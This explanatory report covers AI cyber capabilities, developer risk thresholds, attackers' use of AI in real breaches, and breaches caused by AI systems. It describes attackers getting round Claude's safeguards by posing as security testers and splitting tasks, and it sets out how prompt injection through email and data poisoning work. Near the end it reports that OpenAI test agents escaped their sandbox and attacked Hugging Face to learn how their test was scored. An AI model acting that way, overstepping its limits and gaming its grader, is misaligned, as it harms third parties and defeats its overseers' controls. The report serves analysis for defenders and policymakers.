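Developers' models can be roughly compared on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. In June Epoch AI gave success rates of 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5. In September Irregular reported 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra. If Irregular kept the scenarios the same, Astra's lead over the spring models is large. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and beats Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the tests it published.

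### How developers turn scores into thresholds

A threshold is a level of risk or capability, set in advance, at which a developer has to test further, add safeguards or hold a model back. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four types. Compute thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood or severity of harm, which is what matters, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Outcome thresholds are based on how much the model contributes to a particular harmful event. Capability thresholds are based on what the model can do, and developers use them most for cyber risk because they are more relevant than compute thresholds and easier to measure than risk thresholds.

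The table summarises the members' thresholds as they stood in January 2026. Where a company has several capability levels, it gives the highest.

| Company | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
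| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Any of three outcomes: an automated break-in at a company that follows best practice, automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them, or widespread damage from fraud |
| Microsoft | Helping a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or helping experts devise new attacks on hardened targets |
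| OpenAI | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal |

Most of these thresholds concern either AI that helps people with little expertise carry out attacks or AI that carries out attacks without people. The tests in this section are mainly relevant to the second. The Forum notes that the frameworks generally include little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers could do the most harm.

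Even a high score may not show that a model has crossed a threshold. For example, completing The Last Ones would not show that a model meets Meta's first condition. AISI's network is vulnerable by design, while Meta's example is a company that has installed every patch and requires more than a password to log in. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence and looking especially at tasks that have held attackers back, such as finding unknown flaws or moving through a network. It admits that developers haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough or what counts as "significant" help.

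OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how much judgement this involves. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It had stopped using two older tests, including its own capture-the-flag exercises, because its models were scoring too close to the maximum for the results to mean much. It relied instead on the exploit-building tests, the recent V8 flaws and the work of its experts. (OpenAI calls exploits for previously unknown flaws "zero-day exploits" whether or not attackers have used them.)

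The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts report success against one browser and one operating system. Irregular also reports success against databases and mobile phones, but not against any fully hardened target. A stricter reader could conclude that Astra had not yet reached the threshold. OpenAI took the more cautious view that it had, which obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards before release. Other developers might have reached a different conclusion from the same results, because their thresholds are worded differently.

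### Was Mythos Preview a jump or on trend?

Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee that Mythos Preview's abilities did not reflect a sudden jump (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). His main evidence is a forecast from early 2025 for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix reported bugs in real programs. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview, which Meserole considers only slightly above the forecast.

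SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence about hacking, because its tasks don't involve attacking anything. Comparing scores in percentage points is also misleading near the top of the scale. At the forecast score of 87%, a model solves about 6.7 tasks for each one it fails, while at Mythos Preview's 93% it solves about 13.3. By that ratio, Mythos Preview did twice as well as forecast.

Meserole's second argument is about finding flaws. An AI system found a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used AI models to find 15 previously unknown flaws, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. These findings show that the ability didn't appear suddenly in April 2026, but they can't show whether progress was steady, because the number of flaws a team finds also depends on how much code it searches and how much it spends.

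A week later, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and reached a different conclusion. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and other tests of building exploits or completing attacks. Some earlier comparisons had found little difference between the two models, partly because they used the weaker version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

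Epoch AI largely agrees with Meserole that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It cites curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, in which Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other projects reported many more flaws after the model's release, but Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on looking for them. Curl is a hard case because other AI tools had already searched its code, so the result doesn't rule out that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models on other programs.

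The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. There is good evidence of a jump in models' ability to build exploits, but the evidence on finding flaws fits gradual progress at least as well as a jump. Meserole's employer represents Anthropic, among others, yet Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic call the model's ability to build exploits a "step-change".

AISI's figures suggest that the trend may have been getting steeper. It estimates how long human experts would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It leaves open whether the two models were an exception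 or the start of a faster trend. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the US think tank IAPS, describes an earlier "notable jump" with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Two jumps within three months look more like rapid acceleration than a single break, and Astra's results in September also suggest acceleration.

Meserole has a stronger case that policymakers could have foreseen Mythos Preview, because models had been improving for two years and AISI had detected faster progress before April. Someone who followed the trend would have expected a model like this within the year, though perhaps not in the spring.

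### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-older Opus 4.6 on separate exercises, but on a cyber range called The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has few ranges to test on. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

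The lag limits how long defenders have before anyone can run a similar model without the developer's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to build exploits in ExploitBench, and users who run it themselves can remove its refusals. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI put the cost of one attempt at The Last Ones at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, although V4-Pro got less far in each attempt.

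For Kimi K3, a newer model, the size of the gap depended on the test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by the end of that month. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. By then, the best closed models were succeeding in 6 or 7 of 10. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own report gives a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2, so differences of two or three points between reports mean little.

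A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, but AISI warns against assuming that the lag will hold, since open-weight developers may take longer to reproduce the spring's gains than earlier ones. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. Kimi K3 was still well short of Mythos Preview in July. It did not reach the top level of ExploitBench for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it for about 20.

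## Are attackers doing more damage with AI?

Attackers are using AI in real break-ins, some of which have exposed large amounts of personal data. But nobody has published figures that separate the damage AI added from the damage the same attackers would have done without it. The evidence is strongest on the speed of attacks, weaker on their number and weakest on losses.

### From a flaw to a loss

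An attacker has to find a software flaw, or learn of one when the maker discloses it and issues a patch. The attacker then has to build an exploit and break in before the user installs the patch. After that, the attacker still has to turn access into harm, for example by finding the customer database, copying it and threatening to publish it.

AI saves attackers the most time and skill when they are reading and writing code. It helps a great deal just after a patch is released, when attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was fixed. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) write that disclosures used to give attackers too little detail to reproduce a flaw, so many attacks began only after a researcher had published a working demonstration. One of them has since used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws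 within hours, working only from the public descriptions and the software's change history.

Google's analysts say language models are especially effective on flaws that already have a patch. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports that attackers can concentrate on a few sources for these flaws, such as code versions, release notes and published research. Finding an unknown flaw requires a much wider search.

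AI can also help software makers write patches, but writing them rarely caused delays. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, says makers fixed 96.9% of the issues it reported within its disclosure deadline, normally 90 days. Installing patches is harder to speed up, because users must identify the machines that run the software, test the patch, and accept the risk of interrupting their business.

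Once inside, an intruder can use AI to understand an unfamiliar network and sort what they steal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one breach that went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. In another, the attackers started with a single stolen developer credential and had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Attackers still face other limits. They have to avoid being noticed, and the current tools leave recognisable traces because they favour speed over stealth. The data they steal also has to be worth something, and a victim may refuse to pay a ransom.

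### How much time defenders have

The widely quoted median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw comes from the 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report from Verizon, a US telecoms company. SecurityWeek gives the previous year's figure as 32 days. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data cover incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, so they predate Claude Mythos Preview.

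Organisations also patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to have been exploited, down from 38%. If the 43-day median counts only flaws that organisations eventually fixed, the typical wait is longer.

Time to exploitation is harder to establish. Telecompetitor, covering an older edition of Verizon's report, gives a median of five days for detecting mass exploitation and says organisations took 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws. Google warned in November 2026 that attackers can now use AI to write and launch exploits within hours of a patch, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026).

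The table combines these figures into a rough timeline. Each cell shows the number of days on which attackers have an exploit and the organisation has not installed the patch. The timeline assumes that the maker releases the patch and discloses the flaw on the same day, and it counts the five days from then. "Half a day" stands for Google's "within hours". The day-60 column is based on WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked hundreds of thousands of computers about two months after Microsoft released a patch.

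| Organisation installs the patch after | Attacks start on day 60 | Attacks start on day 5 | Attacks start after half a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 14 days | 0 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 32 days | 0 | 27 | 31.5 |
| 43 days | 0 | 38 | 42.5 |

An organisation that patches in 43 days would have escaped WannaCry, but even when attacks started on day five, it was exposed for 38 days. Attacks now start after half a day, which adds only 4.5 days of exposure, while the slowdown in patching from 32 to 43 days adds 11. Earlier attacks matter more to an organisation that patches in three days, because it used to finish before they began and now finishes after.

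Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) found that exploiting vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* puts exploitation at 31% of breaches. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers' use of AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier, which may explain part of the delay. The 31% figure is a share of all breaches, so it could have grown partly because attackers used stolen passwords less.

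### What attackers have done with AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

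Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing exploits and testing stolen credentials. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes on it. But Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

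The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work AI did, which is different from how much harm it added. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI by using more staff. The labour saving matters more for groups that could never have hired those staff, and Anthropic's later cases include some of these groups.

Those cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. One involves a Russian-speaking espionage operator whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

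Other cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One suspected affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

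None of these attackers used Anthropic's Mythos or Fable models, so large thefts did not require the strongest models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such attacks are. A broader sample is the 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch and anyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one.

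Google also learns about attacks through its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients. In May 2026 Google said that criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such case it had identified. The flaw let attackers bypass the second login step in a popular administration tool. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to use the exploit on many victims, but their errors probably interfered with the plan.

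By November Google had found a more automated system, exploit_agent, on a server its operator had left exposed. The system watches popular web applications for patches, works out what changed, writes an exploit and launches it without human involvement. The server also held stolen data, and the operator seemed to be targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguishes cases like this from attacks that are autonomous at every stage.

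On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source AI security-testing tool that various attackers have used since at least August. The FBI says the tool lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic made in 2025, when a state group still had to build its own framework around Claude.

### Confirmed and inferred use of AI

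These cases differ in how directly they show that attackers used AI, and in how much harm is known to have followed.

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Anthropic's records of what the attackers asked Claude to do | A handful of break-ins |
| Espionage and data theft, December 2025 to August 2026 | The same kind of records | Thefts of identity, payment and company data |
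| exploit_agent | The program itself, found on the operator's server | Stolen data on the same server |
| Exploit reported in May 2026 | Google's inference from features of the code | Probably little, because of the criminals' errors |
| Rise in exploitation in Verizon's data | None that links the rise to AI | 31% of breaches, with or without AI |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, also separates trends from AI's part in them. It concludes that AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, because several sources had seen attackers use AI for both. It gives AI a limited role in data theft, probably secondary to other causes, even though the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%. It adds that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. The judgement on data theft predates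 the ShinyHunters cases, in which AI agents did most of the work in some large thefts, but those cases don't show that such thefts are typical.

### More attacks or worse attacks?

Google's counts suggest that exploitation has become more frequent. NTN24 reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days rose less at first, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, but reached 22 in August.

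These counts of flaws and exploits don't measure the number of victims, because attackers might use one exploit against a single embassy and another against thousands of shops. Disclosures also rise when defenders search harder for flaws. The number of published exploits has become less reliable too. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Google thinks people probably generated them with language models. Defenders had to work out which were real.

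In April 2026, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. He increasingly tied the highest-impact attacks to governments, while criminal threats such as ransomware remained the most common risk (Tabahriti, 2026). AI could therefore make ordinary crime much more frequent without changing the worst attacks, or the reverse, so frequency and severity need to be measured separately.

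Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on large companies, 5% succeed, and each successful attack causes an average loss of $200,000. Total losses are $10 million. Cheap AI tools then allow another 2,000 attempts on small firms, with the same success rate but an average loss of $20,000. The number of successful attacks triples from 50 to 150, but total losses rise by 20%, to $12 million.

Attackers' income is also a poor measure of harm. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. An event of that size can outweigh thousands of smaller attacks, so one year of high losses doesn't establish a trend.

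AI has created at least one new kind of loss. In what Google calls "LLMjacking", criminals break into companies' cloud accounts and run language models at the victim's expense. In some cases Mandiant handled in 2026, a single day's charges exceeded $100,000, and charges in the worst case totaled $1 million. These losses are easy to attribute to AI because they appear on the cloud bill, but they are much smaller than those from a major ransomware attack.

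### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The offence-defence balance has several meanings, including how much each side must invest to win and how much damage attacks do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that it is more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance than which side the balance currently favours.

Attackers need only one usable flaw, so defenders have to deal with all of them. But defenders can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and when a maker fixes a flaw, every user who installs the patch is protected from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that attackers usually need several steps, and defenders may notice any of them. If an attack takes five steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of stopping it at each, it succeeds about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

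Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. To see why, consider a simple model in which a program has ten flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, independently. The attacker then has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰.

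If both sides find 10% of the flaws on average, this probability is 61%. It rises to 94% if both improve to 50%, then falls to 61% at 90% and 9% at 99%. Equal progress therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. But if the attacker improves to 90% while the defender stays at 10%, the attacker is almost certain to have a usable flaw.

Real programs are more complicated, since new code brings new flaws and some flaws are more useful than others. Defenders' searches can also help attackers. When a defender finds a flaw and the maker publishes a patch, attackers learn where the flaw was. This doesn't harm users who have installed the patch, but if defenders find more flaws, users who are slow to install patches can be less safe for a time.

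The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* covers Horne's statement of April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He expected AI increasingly to expose organisations that had neglected their security, but thought that models' ability to find flaws could ultimately benefit defenders. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* also quotes him as saying that the new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities. This fits Google's observation that attackers still mostly use known, unfixed flaws, only faster and at greater scale. Familiar precautions should therefore still work if organisations take them in time.

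### Organisations that patch slowly

Murphy and Stone argue that the overall balance matters little to what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which spend little on security and depend on old software. They cite a 2025 government survey in which only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and only 40% had adopted two-factor login.

Low spending on security may have been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and most weak organisations escaped notice. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 1% chance of earning $100,000, an expected return of $1,000. An attacker who would have to spend $5,000 worth of time on it will look elsewhere. If AI cuts that cost to $100, the attack becomes worth trying, even though the firm's defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to bring in more attackers by lowering the skill required,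 and to make attackers harder to identify and prosecute.

Such organisations can't always improve quickly, even when they know their weaknesses. Equifax, a US credit agency, heard about a serious flaw in March 2017 and began patching at once, but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million people before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Murphy and Stone think an AI tool that catalogues a company's software could have found the application. But an internal audit years earlier had recommended simpler measures, automated patching and a complete inventory of systems, and Equifax had failed to act on that advice.

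Some organisations also have to wait for their suppliers to provide a fix. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, makers of industrial controls and network equipment took weeks to pass on a fix for software inside their products, and some had gone out of business and never did. In May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the agency advised them to start with systems that face the internet, automate updates where possible and consider giving up old technology that they can't secure.

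Murphy and Stone made their forecast in August 2025, before most of the cases described here. The FBI's alert and Google's findings support their claims about cheaper attacks and faster exploits. Their central prediction is that losses will rise disproportionately among those who are slow to patch, and neither source shows that this has happened. The prediction could prove wrong if the added attacks earn too little to be worth repeating, or if cloud providers and software makers install more patches for their customers.

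### Data that would show a change in total harm

Annual losses across a fixed group of organisations would be better evidence of damage than a count of AI-related incidents, which will rise because investigators now look for signs of AI. Those losses should include recovery costs and harm to customers. Insurance claims record some of this, but many small firms have no cyber insurance. The figures would need to cover several years, or be shown with and without the largest events.

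To link a rise in losses to AI, researchers would also have to compare organisations and types of attack. If Murphy and Stone are right, losses should grow fastest among organisations that patch slowly, especially losses from flaws that already had a patch. An equal rise among fast and slow patchers would point to another cause, such as more phishing. For each flaw, researchers would need to know when the patch was released, when the first attack happened and when each organisation installed the patch. The comparison of 43 days with "within hours" lacks these dates, because the two figures come from different sources and probably concern different flaws.

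If Verizon keeps its usual reporting period, its 2027 report will cover November 2025 to October 2026, including the first six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

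## How do AI systems themselves cause security breaches?

A company can suffer an AI-related breach even if no attacker has AI of their own. Its staff may give confidential data to an AI tool, and outsiders may manipulate its AI systems through the material those systems read or learn from. Attackers may take over an AI system or its credentials, as in the Binance theft of October 2026. An AI agent may also exceed its task without any attacker involved, as when test agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems.

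### Staff disclose data to a tool

Suppose a lawyer pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot to get a summary. The text leaves the network of the lawyer's company for the provider's servers, and the provider may store it on terms the company never negotiated. Outsiders can then get it if they break into the provider's systems or steal the lawyer's password, or if the lawyer shares a link to the conversation. Some providers also train later models on conversations from consumer accounts, and models occasionally reproduce passages from their training data.

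"Shadow AI" is security staff's term for AI tools that employees use for work without approval. The company may never find out that employees have sent data to such a tool. It has no contract with the provider, no record of what was sent and no easy way to have it deleted.

An approved tool can also leak data, for example between departments. Many companies connect an assistant to their shared files, and it answers from any document the person asking is allowed to open. If the personnel department saved a salary list in a folder open to everyone, the mistake may have gone unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look. The assistant will find the list as soon as someone asks what a colleague earns. Someone who steals an employee's login can also use the assistant to search every file that employee can open.

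Disclosed text may stay on the provider's servers without anyone misusing it, so it is hard to say how much harm such disclosures cause. Even so, data leaks were the top concern about generative AI in the World Economic Forum's survey.

### Outsiders plant instructions

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without an account with the company. Suppose an employee uses an agent that can read their inbox and send email. The attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for the agent. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's email, the agent reads the attacker's message and may follow the instructions, for instance by forwarding a confidential file. It then gives the employee an ordinary-looking summary.

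A language model can cause a breach because it receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, including the developer's rules, the employee's request and the attacker's email, and computes its next output from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority over others. But the priority is only a tendency the model has learned, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

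Databases once had a similar problem, when attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. That solution doesn't work for language models, because a model has to interpret an email to summarise it, and it uses the same process to follow instructions. Sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in an installation guide.

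In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected in the comments that the proof behind this claim concerns users who try to make a model break its rules, and that a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection seems fair, since current models lack a reliable boundary between the two, but this doesn't show that no model could have one.

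### How often prompt injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents built on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

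The participants could see the agent's conversation with the user and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, though an attacker who can adapt over several exchanges might do better. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and against models from several developers, which suggests a weakness in how models follow instructions rather than a fault in one product.

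Success rates per attempt can be misleading because attackers can try again. Schneier quotes results from a later benchmark in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. For two smaller versions of GPT-5.6, the 15-attempt rates were 30.4% and 43.9%.

If each attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate is about half that, which suggests that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios but usually fail in others, even when repeated. A company's agent could be in either group, so the average is a poor guide to its risk.

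Attackers can also send the same message to many agents. If 10,000 agents read a planted message and 0.2% follow it, the attacker gains control of 20.

Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark. But according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the earlier Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, a decline that Anthropic's documentation reported beneath a reassuring headline. In the results Schneier quotes, Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8, with attack success rates of 2.6% and 5.5% respectively within 15 attempts, so whether a newer model appears more resistant can depend on the test.

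### Outsiders poison the data

Data poisoning changes what a model learns in training rather than what it reads during a task. Suppose a bank trains a fraud-detection model on past payments and labels a payment legitimate if no customer disputes it. A criminal who controls several accounts can send small payments between them for months in a distinctive pattern. Nobody disputes these payments, so the bank labels them legitimate. After the next round of training, the model is more likely to let through a large theft that follows the same pattern.

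An injected instruction normally stops working once the agent no longer reads the text that contains it. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters, so its effect lasts until the bank works out which records to remove and retrains the model. Poisoning gives the attacker less control, though, since they can't be sure the bank will use their records or that the records will have the intended effect.

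A false entry in a company's reference documents falls between the two. An assistant that looks up answers in those documents will repeat the entry until someone deletes it, but removing it doesn't require retraining the model.

### Attackers take over the system

Attackers can also target an AI system as they would any other valuable software. They may copy a model's parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards, or steal the keys to a company's account and use models at the company's expense, which is known as LLMjacking. If the system is an agent, they may be after its access to other machines.

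The theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, involved a tampered installer for an AI coding tool, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which summarises the exchange's incident report. An engineer downloaded the installer in June. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September they approached another employee with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding assignment that infected his work computer.

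On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two other engineers' devices. On one device they found a permission to deploy software. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run their own program near the systems that authorise withdrawals, and took more than $6.3 billion. Binance says it has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state-sponsored hacking group. North Korea has rejected the accusation.

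How the attackers used the AI tool is not public. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes Binance as writing of "compromised internal AI tooling", while ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool. The attackers may have exploited a flaw in the tool's software, manipulated its model, or used the tool as the infected computer's owner could. Only manipulating the model would exploit a weakness specific to AI.

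### How much AI mattered in the Binance theft

Before Binance published its report, analysts saw no sign of AI in the theft, as Goncalo Magalhaes of the security firm Immunefi said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026). He added that once attackers control software with permission to sign withdrawals, it hardly matters whether the secret keys are safe.

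After the report came out, Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, said he considers the use of the victim's own AI tool a new element, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. The other steps, which needed no language model, relied on an infected installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad deployment permissions.

Binance's co-founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more weight on AI. In Asianet Newsable's *Binance Co-Founder CZ Warns AI Is Making Hacking Easier*, he says that AI can search code for flaws more thoroughly than people could, which puts every bank and exchange at risk. Nothing in the published account shows that these attackers used AI to search code, though Zhao may be right about hacking in general. He is also a shareholder, and blaming a general rise in AI hacking is more comfortable for Binance than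 blaming its own permissions.

Segal's reading fits the published facts better. The AI tool helped the attackers get from one computer to two others, but they had been working on Binance since June and might well have found another way. The deployment permission was more important, because it gave whoever controlled an engineer's computer access to customers' money. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security similarly told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to a loss of this size.

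### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test, which asked each agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it had switched off the safeguards that its public models have. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access.

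The agents could still install software packages through a shared service inside OpenAI's network. The service had its own internet connection, and it failed to isolate the agents, which used it to get online and to leave messages for one another.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*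 (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the platform's public models or datasets.

METR found that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored, although OpenAI (2026) had at first said that they did it to get the solutions. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scoring program to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the break-in.

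Impossible tasks contributed to the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In some of the 198, the flaw could not be exploited, so an agent that kept trying could succeed only by cheating.

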